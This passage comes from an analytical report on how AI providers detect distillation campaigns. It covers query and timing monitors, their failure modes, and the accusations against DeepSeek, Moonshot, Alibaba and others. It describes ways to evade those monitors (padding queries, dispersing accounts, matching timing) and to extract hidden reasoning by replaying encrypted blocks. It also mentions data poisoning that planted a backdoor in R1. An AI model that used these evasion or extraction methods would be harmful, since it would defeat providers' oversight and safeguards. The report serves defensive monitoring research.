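Next, the monitor compares every pair of accounts and records in a table whether they depart from normal in the same direction. If the users are independent, the table is random noise, and mathematical theory predicts how strong a pattern noise can produce. Accounts that work through the same material add a stronger pattern, and the largest weights in that pattern (the table's top eigenvector) point to the accounts responsible.

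Khilar's first version failed when a campaign's accounts also sent ordinary queries, a practice known as padding. The table gave more weight to accounts with large departures, such as a student who only asks about chemistry, and padding made the campaign's departures small. The fix, which Khilar calls hollowing, scales every account's departure to the same size and deletes each account's comparison with itself. Padding shrinks an account's departure without changing its direction, so accounts with a common purpose still have similar directions.

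The monitor then takes the smallest set of accounts that carries half the weight of the pattern and scores it. The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies of each other. It works because it compares two properties of the same group, so it barely changes when the whole week's traffic drifts. Khilar had expected it to work by singling out machine-made training questions, but later tests ruled out that explanation. Khilar sets the threshold using whole past weeks of traffic and never shuffles accounts or queries to imitate harmless traffic, because shuffling would erase the ordinary coordination that the monitor has to tolerate.

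### Seventeen weeks the monitor had never seen

Khilar designed the monitor on WildChat data from April 2023 to April 2024, treating each hashed IP address as one account, then froze everything and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The test campaign had 50 accounts, each sending about 33 questions a week from a public set of maths problems. Khilar compared three detectors: one that uses the original table, one that uses the hollowed table, and one that searches the hollowed table for up to 20 suspicious groups at once.

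| Detector | False alarms | Plain campaigns caught | Half-padded campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.0–1.8% | 86–90% | 0% |
| Hollowed table | 0.3–1.9% | 100% | 50–96% |
| Hollowed table, up to 20 groups | 0–2.5% | 97–100% | 0% |

(The ranges cover two sentence encoders and two ways of choosing which accounts to monitor.)

None of the three methods caught the campaign that is hardest to detect in theory in more than 4% of weeks. The hollowed table is clearly the best of them, and its result with padded campaigns is impressive for a method that uses only text.

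These false alarm rates are per week for the whole monitored population, so they aren't comparable with per-account rates. At 1.9%, a provider would get about one false alarm a year. An alarm also provides good leads. On the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts that the original version named belonged to the campaign, though it named only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

The monitor flags groups of accounts that share an unusual subject, whatever their purpose, so it flagged customers running a maths benchmark from several accounts about as often as it flagged campaigns. It also misses campaigns without a narrow subject. On the development weeks, the original version caught 93% of maths campaigns, 62% of coding campaigns and 1% of campaigns that used a broad set of general instructions. Query volume has the opposite bias, so a provider would want to monitor both subject and volume.

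WildChat records people chatting, but a distillation campaign would mostly use an API, where customers run scripts and templates. Harmless coordination is presumably higher among those customers, which would raise the barrier. Even within WildChat, one measure of harmless coordination rose from 1.14 times the level of shuffled traffic in the development weeks to 2.22 times in the later ones. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, though Khilar published the code and 184 predictions written down before each experiment, 74 of which failed.

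All of these methods also need a history that is free of campaigns. Liu and colleagues mixed attacking queries into their harmless reference. When attacking queries made up 1% of the reference, detection at the 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, the test flagged 62.7% of harmless windows, because clean traffic now looked abnormal. Khilar found that if a campaign had already been growing during the calibration weeks, the hollowed detector caught it 32% of the time instead of 98%, and the other two caught it 2% of the time or less. With a 1% threshold, the top 1% of past scores sets the alarm level, so a few contaminated weeks are enough to raise it. Khilar suggests keeping a frozen copy of old traffic as a second reference. In one test on the development weeks, this raised detection from 12% to 44%, but with 5.2% false alarms.

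A provider that began monitoring only when a treaty took effect might mistake distillation campaigns already under way for normal traffic.

### Campaigns that are a tiny share of the accounts

These tests differ most from a real provider in the campaign's share of accounts. Khilar's 50 campaign accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each window. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%.

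When Khilar enlarged the population until the campaign made up 2.5% of the accounts or less, no detector had both a usable false alarm rate and a usable detection rate. In another test, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into increasingly large populations while keeping the campaign at 50 accounts. The original detector caught every campaign that made up 20% of the accounts, 80% of those at 5%, 42% at 2%, 15% at 1% and none at 0.5%, even though Khilar chose these thresholds with hindsight, which no provider could do.

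When Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of the campaign's accounts, they scored above the threshold at every population size, so the evidence was still there. The monitor was picking the wrong accounts, because a larger population contains more harmless groups with strong patterns of their own. Searching up to 20 groups at once mostly solved this for campaigns without padding. It found 93–100% of them in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but again with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With thresholds set in advance, the false alarm rate never fell below 5%.

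Testing customers in small batches doesn't help either. A campaign's accounts would land in different batches, and every detector failed in all 352 tests where each batch held only one of them. Khilar concludes against using the monitor at realistic shares. The pooled populations were also probably easier than real ones, since mixing weeks removes much of the coordination within a week.

Detection at small shares may still be possible. The successful scores for the true account list suggest that a better way of choosing groups could exist. A provider also has timing, payment and network data that Khilar deliberately left out. But nobody has published a query-only monitor that works at the scale of a large provider.

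### What an undetected campaign learns

Student models also learned less from campaigns that avoided detection. Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, on the answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model scored 3.5% before training and gained 10.4 points from 3,000 of the plain campaign's answers. No campaign that evaded every detector produced a gain of more than 4.4 points, 42% of the plain campaign's gain. These campaigns ran short of questions that were both useful for training and hard to distinguish from ordinary users' questions.

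The 42% figure rests on very little data. On a test of 400 problems, 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The experiment used one student model, one skill and two training runs, and the answers came from public datasets and old chat logs, not a live teacher.

The penalty also applies only when the student lacks the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already solve about a third of the problems, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. Half-padded and natural-looking sets of questions worked just as well. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation of the *s1* results. For any skill that a state's open-weight starting model nearly has, making the queries look ordinary would therefore not reduce the gain from training. The penalty would apply to skills that the model lacks, which are probably the ones that matter most for a treaty.

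Even a successful alarm comes after the student has learned something. At 1,640 queries a week, the plain campaign typically triggered its first alarm in week one, when the student had already gained 8.8 points from the answers. Under the stricter rule that limits false alarms over the whole monitoring period, the original detector took three weeks, and by then the gain had reached 12.7 points.

### Starting from accounts already known

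Query monitoring does much better when other evidence has already exposed part of a campaign. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar looked for the 50 accounts whose queries moved most closely with theirs. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, this recovered 96–100% of the campaign, including the accounts known at the start. The result assumes the provider knows the campaign's size and, again, uses thresholds set in hindsight. Still, it suggests that a shared credit card or block of network addresses linking a third of the accounts could lead the provider to most of the rest.

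Providers can also use timing to help detect a distributed campaign, without reading any text. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. A campaign needs a dispatcher, software that decides which account sends each request, and many dispatchers leave a timing pattern in the logs.

Take eight workers, each of them a program that sends a request and waits for the whole answer before sending the next, and let them share 40 accounts. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon starts. The accounts take turns. To measure this, let *X*ᵢ be the number of requests that account *i* has in progress and *N* the total for the group, and compute

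$R = \text{Var}(N) / \sum_i \text{Var}(X_i)$

The ratio is about 1 for independent users and about 0.2 for the eight workers if each is busy 80% of the time. Some dispatchers produce more specific patterns. If a dispatcher assigns requests to accounts in a fixed order, accounts next to each other on its list are busy at overlapping times, and Khilar could reconstruct the order of the list from that overlap.

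Khilar then tested whether a few known accounts could lead to the others. Starting from 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked all remaining accounts by how well their timing fitted the campaign. In a laboratory set-up with 742 accounts, after 20 minutes it ranked a true campaign account above an unrelated one 92–100% of the time for four common types of dispatcher, and 64–81% of the time for others. For the same four types, the figure was 94–100% when Khilar planted simulated campaigns among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in the logs of Chutes, a public platform for running AI models. This evidence is stronger than the chat data because it uses real production logs.

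Searching without any known accounts worked less well. In three separate hours of Chutes traffic, the search failed to find the planted campaign whose accounts took turns in a fixed order. It did find a group of 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. The counts would have varied far more if the requests had been assigned at random, so a single counter was almost certainly distributing them. Nobody outside the platform knows who ran the accounts, and they may have been legitimate. A simulated company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts also looked exactly like a campaign. Timing can show that accounts share infrastructure, but finding out why requires other evidence.

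If a campaign's timing matches that of independent customers, no timing test can separate them. Khilar estimated how much this evasion would slow an attacker who knew every detector. When providers limited each account to a few requests a minute and the attacker could run only a few workers at once, the best evasion kept 55–61% of the campaign's speed. With generous limits, evasion barely slowed the campaign. Providers could therefore slow campaigns that evade detection by tightening account limits, though this would also affect honest customers.

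A provider can also run experiments on its own traffic. In one of Khilar's experiments, the provider delays the end of a randomly chosen half of its answers by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then uses a different account, that account's next request also arrives late, but only after a delayed answer. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how likely such a link would be by chance, regardless of other traffic or contamination in its historical data. In the laboratory, the method linked accounts that shared dispatchers with regular timing, and none of the 50 groups of simulated human users produced a result significant at the 1% level. The link weakened when the campaign's timing was irregular.

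Khilar's earlier paper proposed a longer, twelve-week experiment in which the provider slows down a suspect group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulation, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged a harmless team with backup accounts in 82–98% of runs.

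## The 2025 accusation against DeepSeek

Researchers who plant a simulated campaign in a provider's logs know which accounts belong to it, but in the first famous real case, only the accuser has seen the logs. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI Alleges DeepSeek Used Its Models for AI Training* (2025) reported that by January 29, OpenAI was claiming to have evidence that DeepSeek had used its models to train a competing one. An unnamed source quoted in the article said the problem was taking outputs off the platform to build one's own model. OpenAI sells distillation tools to businesses, so the complaint was about what DeepSeek did with the outputs, which would have happened on DeepSeek's computers, where OpenAI has no records.

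OpenAI also opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times in February 2026. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, gives a stronger version, in which both companies claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

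The same week, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, also accused DeepSeek, telling Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not say in that remark what the evidence was. His claim made the headline of Nolan (2025), *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, in Fortune.

Outsiders could check how DeepSeek's model described itself, and users noticed that it tended to call itself ChatGPT or refer to OpenAI's policies, according to Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*. A former Google and LinkedIn employee quoted there thought distillation was likely but expected proof to be hard to find because distillation is easy to disguise. DeepSeek's papers openly described distillation, but in that work R1 was the teacher and models from Meta and Alibaba were the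 students.

### What OpenAI told Congress

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, lists four findings, one of which is that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create its model. The most specific evidence reporters quoted from it came from OpenAI. According to CyberScoop, an unnamed OpenAI executive told the committee that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees circumventing guardrails to extract reasoning outputs, which "can be used" for distillation. Straight Arrow News' *DeepSeek AI manipulates answers and steals data, investigation finds* adds the committee's allegation that the employees used fake accounts. According to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025), OpenAI also thought DeepSeek had most likely used open-source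 models.

The executive described access to OpenAI's models and a possible use for the outputs. Others made stronger claims. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped the "highly likely" and stated as fact that DeepSeek's training had used material unlawfully obtained from American models. A year later Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated its finding. But *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites two articles for this, a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's investigation and the Fortune story about Sacks, and neither can corroborate the original accusations because both are reports of them.

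The claim that the extraction was "unlawful" is also doubtful. *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, an analysis by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that OpenAI's terms assign ownership of outputs to the user. Even if OpenAI proved that DeepSeek had extracted its models' outputs, it would probably hold no copyright in them. It could still complain that DeepSeek broke its terms of service, a much less serious accusation than theft.

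OpenAI went into more detail in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg, which saw the memo, reported three claims about DeepSeek's conduct:

- Accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers, services that pass requests along and so mask where they come from.
- DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect outputs in "programmatic ways".
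- OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

OpenAI based the first claim on an internal review and also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers. Mahmood quotes the memo on "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" and reports OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers now also use its models to filter data and to stand in for human feedback during training. OpenAI made similar accusations against other Chinese companies, some university laboratories and, occasionally, Russian users. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI described their usage as "highly beneficial" for building competing models. OpenAI based that judgement of what the outputs would be useful for on the pattern of requests.

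The memo makes the earlier accusation more believable but doesn't prove it, because it mostly concerns later activity, which Bloomberg reported was meant for DeepSeek's next generation of models. Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, nevertheless said Chinese companies would go on distilling "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Neither Bloomberg nor Mahmood gives a count of accounts or exchanges from the memo. Anthropic published such counts for DeepSeek and two other companies 11 days later. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

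### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to reporters about the memo. It had not responded about the committee's report either when Claims Journal published *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Its fullest answer came in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In response to referees' comments, DeepSeek had clarified what kinds of data it trained on, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

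DeepSeek-AI gives its clarification in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It says this text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It denies deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining.

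DeepSeek says its own models produced the reasoning examples for the later stages. It had R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, attempt thousands of problems several times each. It kept the attempts that were correct and readable, and had its V3 model tidy them up. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style and checked the results. This "cold start" set gave R1 its starting point for reinforcement learning. A later training set of 804,745 examples came mostly from an intermediate version of R1.

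According to DeepSeek's table, this later set held about 4.3 billion tokens, a third less than Epoch AI's estimate. Roughly 94% of them are in mathematics, code, science and logic, where DeepSeek says it generated the reasoning itself. The remaining 178,000 examples, about 250 million tokens, cover general tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for these, and its description of the reuse does not explain where V3's examples came from. An outside model could have written some of them, but they are an unlikely source of the mathematical reasoning R1 is known for.

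The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave DeepSeek no point for disclosing how it acquired its data, because the company had not fully explained the step from V3 to R1. It did give a point for naming the sources of synthetic data, based on the Nature supplement. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* recounts its author's critical review in another journal, which called the training-data disclosure opaque and the work hard to reproduce.

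The original January 2025 paper left more room for suspicion. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek said it had explored several ways to make the cold-start set, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers", but didn't name the models. Mahmood cites the paper for his estimate that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. That number fits the cold-start set, but DeepSeek's later supplement attributes the set to R1-Zero and V3. So the paper can support Mahmood's figure only if the supplement is false or incomplete.

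### Answers that were already on the web

People have been posting ChatGPT's answers on forums, blogs and question-and-answer sites since 2022. Developers' web crawlers collect those pages, and a base model pretrained on them learns ChatGPT's phrasing, facts and worked solutions. It also learns that a chatbot asked what it is usually replies "ChatGPT", and it will sometimes give that reply itself unless later training thoroughly replaces it.

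A tiny share of the web is enough to matter. If one token in a million of V3-Base's pretraining text had come from OpenAI's models, that would be 14.8 million tokens, three times as many as in the final *s1* training set. (The comparison is loose, since the *s1* examples were carefully chosen and a crawl isn't.)

Mahmood treats V3's habit of calling itself ChatGPT as a sign of how much distillation took place. But his own testimony illustrates how a model can pick up behavior from scraped public text without distillation. He describes a researcher who planted manipulated text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek's crawler collected the text, and R1 had a hidden weakness that the researcher could use to bypass its safety training. Mahmood also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to implant such a weakness in a model with 13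 billion parameters. Planted triggers are a special case, but if a few hundred documents can teach a model a trigger, the many ChatGPT transcripts on the web can presumably teach it to call itself ChatGPT.

The effect on the evidence is easy to see in numbers. Suppose 80% of models distilled from ChatGPT would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so would 60% of models that merely trained on the same web. Someone who started out thinking distillation was as likely as not should then move from 50% to

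0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

The percentages are invented, but any behaviour that a model could also learn from web text gives only weak evidence of distillation. Similar prose style is weak evidence for the same reason, and DeepSeek's annotators deliberately shaped R1's first-person reasoning. More careful tests on the finished model can look for traces that are less likely to come from web text.

Contamination of web data with ChatGPT output doesn't explain everything OpenAI alleged. The web contains many of ChatGPT's final answers but should contain far fewer of the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from its customers. If DeepSeek employees extracted many of these traces, they obtained data that a web crawler could not have collected.

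Even R1-Zero, which had no teacher, may have benefited from OpenAI's models without anyone at DeepSeek querying them. DeepSeek suggests in the supplement that the mathematical and code-related text in V3-Base's pretraining set let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick the good ones. Some of that text may have been generated by OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI's logs could have added

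By the end of 2025, there was good reason to believe that V3-Base had learned from some OpenAI text, since DeepSeek had admitted it. The claim that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's restrictions to collect outputs was plausible and fairly specific, but it rested on the word of OpenAI, which was losing business to a free competitor. There was little public evidence that R1 owed its abilities to those outputs. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judged distillation likely "given the incentives and widely available methods", an argument that would apply to almost any developer trying to catch up.

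OpenAI's private records could have strengthened the middle claim a great deal.

| Alleged conduct | What a provider's records could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tied to DeepSeek employees | Names, emails, payments, network addresses, dates of use | Whether the employees were collecting training data |
| Access through third-party routers | The router's account and address, and the full text of each request | Who sent the request, unless the router's operator cooperates |
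| Code for collecting outputs in bulk | Regular timing, repeated templates, number of requests | Whether the outputs went into training |

Bulk collection by software is weak evidence by itself, because programming interfaces are made for software to use. DeepSeek also had an ordinary reason to query OpenAI's models, since its papers compare its scores with theirs. But exams such as GPQA Diamond and the AIME are short, so a company could run a dozen of them several times with tens of thousands of requests. Benchmarking could account for the few thousand samples that Mahmood suggests, but hundreds of thousands of requests for step-by-step reasoning would be hard to explain that way.

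Dates for the extraction would also have helped, but the OpenAI statement that CyberScoop quotes gives none. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so anything it collected after R1's release could have gone only into later models. OpenAI and Microsoft may have noticed something earlier, but they opened their joint investigation after R1 was out. By then OpenAI had a suspect to search for, which a treaty monitor looking for an unknown campaign would lack.

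To show that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs, an investigator would have to compare OpenAI's logs with DeepSeek's training data. A language model seldom produces the same long answer word for word twice. If a thousand answers that OpenAI had sent to suspect accounts also appeared in DeepSeek's set of 804,745 examples, and nobody had posted them online, contamination could not explain the match. Finding none would clear this set, but not data that DeepSeek had rewritten or used only for grading. OpenAI could have supplied its logs at any time, but the comparison also required training data that only DeepSeek could supply.

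## Campaigns that providers reported in 2026

Providers began publishing figures on distillation campaigns in February 2026. Google reported that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model to try to clone it, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. A campaign of that size could come from a large company or from a few graduate students, since Muennighoff's team sent Gemini more than half as many requests for *s1*.

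On 23 February Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, in each case with "high confidence". Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so any use of Claude by these companies would have broken its rules.

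### How Anthropic recognised the February campaigns

The synchronised accounts with shared payment methods belonged to DeepSeek's campaign, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Besides reasoning exercises and grading tasks, the accounts sent requests for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use the answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Few other customers would need these alternatives in bulk, so the requests for them are better evidence of purpose than the reasoning exercises.

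Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types over several access routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Its requests focused on agent work, coding, data analysis and computer vision. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic identified MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the requests against MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a large shift across many accounts suggests that one operator controlled them, although honest customers also upgrade quickly.

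Several of these clues came from carelessness. A state service hiding a treaty violation would presumably not pay for many accounts with the same card or let senior staff send requests under details that identify them. A collector would find it harder to avoid switching to new models, since it wants the best teacher available.

### Seven companies in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them.

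| Company | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu in China) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

(The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover all 92 days.)

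Alibaba's requests were the easiest to recognise because its software added the same prompt to each one, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, which would be about 5% of the traffic at a provider answering 60 million a day. Liu and colleagues' test caught most attacks at that share.

Stopping the campaign was harder. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Such evasion is a serious problem for a company protecting its product, but less serious for a treaty monitor, whose main job would be to identify and report the campaign.

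According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Both companies also saved exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

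Under Khilar's theory, campaigns like these should be very hard to detect from queries alone, because the questions come from ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed them, but one possible clue is that the customers' data didn't fit the accounts. A Moonshot customer that Anthropic thinks likely had links to the Chinese army uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and a DeepSeek customer's requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.

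Z.AI's conduct comes closest to what a treaty would be meant to prevent. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. It had another American company's best model solve them and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Z.AI had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but stopped using it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic gives no separate count for this campaign. As with *s1*, neither provider would have seen the whole project in its own logs.

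Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic began as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material. This is weak evidence of that intent, since software companies often offer free trials. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. Anthropic gives no volumes for either company.

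### What Anthropic could see inside the laboratories

Anthropic also describes what the companies did with the answers. For example, it says Alibaba's transcripts helped train three generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic doesn't state its basis for this claim, and OpenAI could not have learned from records of bulk requests what DeepSeek did with the answers.

The most likely basis is that the laboratories also used Claude as a programmer. SenseTime used it to write the distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used it to help develop internal infrastructure for building models. A provider can read the training code in such requests and perhaps follow the progress of the run. This is much better evidence of distillation than query volume or timing, but it exists only because the companies trusted a competitor's model with their own work. A government ministry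 violating a treaty would have a strong reason to avoid giving a provider this evidence.

The exchange volumes overstate how much training data the companies collected. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, so some answers may have gone only to its customers. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times its February total, but the share used for training is unknown. Still, Lambert judged DeepSeek's collection too small to matter based on the February figure, and that judgement would be hard to defend for July.

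### The July campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the reasoning traces it hides from customers. Activity began at a low level around 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reported that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign.

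OpenAI's model returns its reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. The operators moved these blocks into other conversations and asked the model to write out their contents. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did much the same with the references that Claude returns in place of its reasoning. OpenAI has since closed a pathway that let people replay another user's encrypted reasoning.

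OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. It gave no technical evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it wouldn't share more "for security reasons". It also said it didn't know whether all the activity was related. OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the extraction succeeded (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

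Independent researchers tested a related method on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and it worked until the companies fixed the problem. The tests show that the technique was real, but they took place around when OpenAI says the first low-level activity occurred, so some of the early traffic could have come from researchers. Anthropic's claim that Moonshot used a similar technique the same summer makes OpenAI's attribution more believable, but the two accounts aren't fully independent because both companies share information about distillation with other providers and OpenAI published after Anthropic.

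OpenAI has also studied how much a student model gains from its teacher's hidden reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, describes two students that started from the same pretrained model and learned programming and defensive security tasks from the same teacher. One saw the exact reasoning traces, and the other saw only what a customer normally sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when both models could use the most computing tested, and the other student did better with less, according to the Spanish news site OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the traces therefore seems to limit what a student gains, but a state could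 still learn a good deal from ordinary answers.

### Requests per account

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how hard each account worked.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Z.AI, cleaning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
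| July spike at OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The estimates assume that the accounts shared the work evenly and, for Z.AI, that the 273 accounts sent all the cleaning traffic. OpenAI's figure covers only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent others.

A simple limit on volume could flag an account that sends hundreds of requests a day, though many business accounts send that many too. Accounts that send two or six a day look like those of ordinary users. Khilar's simulated accounts sent about five a day, and per-account monitors almost never caught them. OpenAI and Anthropic still caught the low-volume campaigns against them, so they must have used something other than volume per account. The extraction pattern OpenAI reported is an obvious candidate, because few ordinary users would ask a model to decrypt reasoning from another conversation.

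This advantage may not last. A request for hidden reasoning looks suspicious in itself, unlike a request for a well-explained answer to a chemistry question. Most campaigns on record went after protected material or left other strong clues, and providers would find it harder to notice a campaign that collected only ordinary answers.

In the September report, Anthropic describes an unnamed laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude refused most of them, and the laboratory used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. This suggests that a provider that recognises such tests in time may be able to warn others before most of the data is collected.

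### How long the campaigns ran

Of the three providers, only OpenAI gave both start and end dates, which were 27 days apart. It isn't clear when OpenAI first noticed the activity. CyberScoop writes that the company spotted it on 1 July, but OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" could also describe activity that its staff found later in the logs. Full disruption took four days from the first day of the spike.

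Anthropic's September report gives the periods over which it counted exchanges, and the campaigns may have run longer. Anthropic first publicly accused Alibaba in late June, when it described the "largest known distillation attack" against its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic's later count runs into July, so the accusation doesn't seem to have ended the collection immediately.

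Part of the delay may be deliberate. Anthropic says it tries to attribute accounts on reselling networks to a specific organisation instead of banning them one by one, so it can act against the whole operation at once. Attribution requires time and continuing traffic. A treaty body would also have to choose between stopping a campaign early and finding out who ordered it.

### Replies from China and the accusers' interests

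In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to the security company Aviatrix. Moonshot denied the same month that it had created K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's September report doesn't repeat the White House's claim. It says that nearly all the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.AI's. But Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out that it collected Claude's answers without relying on them to build K3.

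Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies it accuses, MiniMax and Alibaba among them. Alibaba did not respond in November when Reuters asked about Chinese researchers' use of American models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper doesn't confirm Anthropic's account of 2026, but it shows, independently of Anthropic, that people at Alibaba had previously trained Qwen models on the output of American models.

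Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

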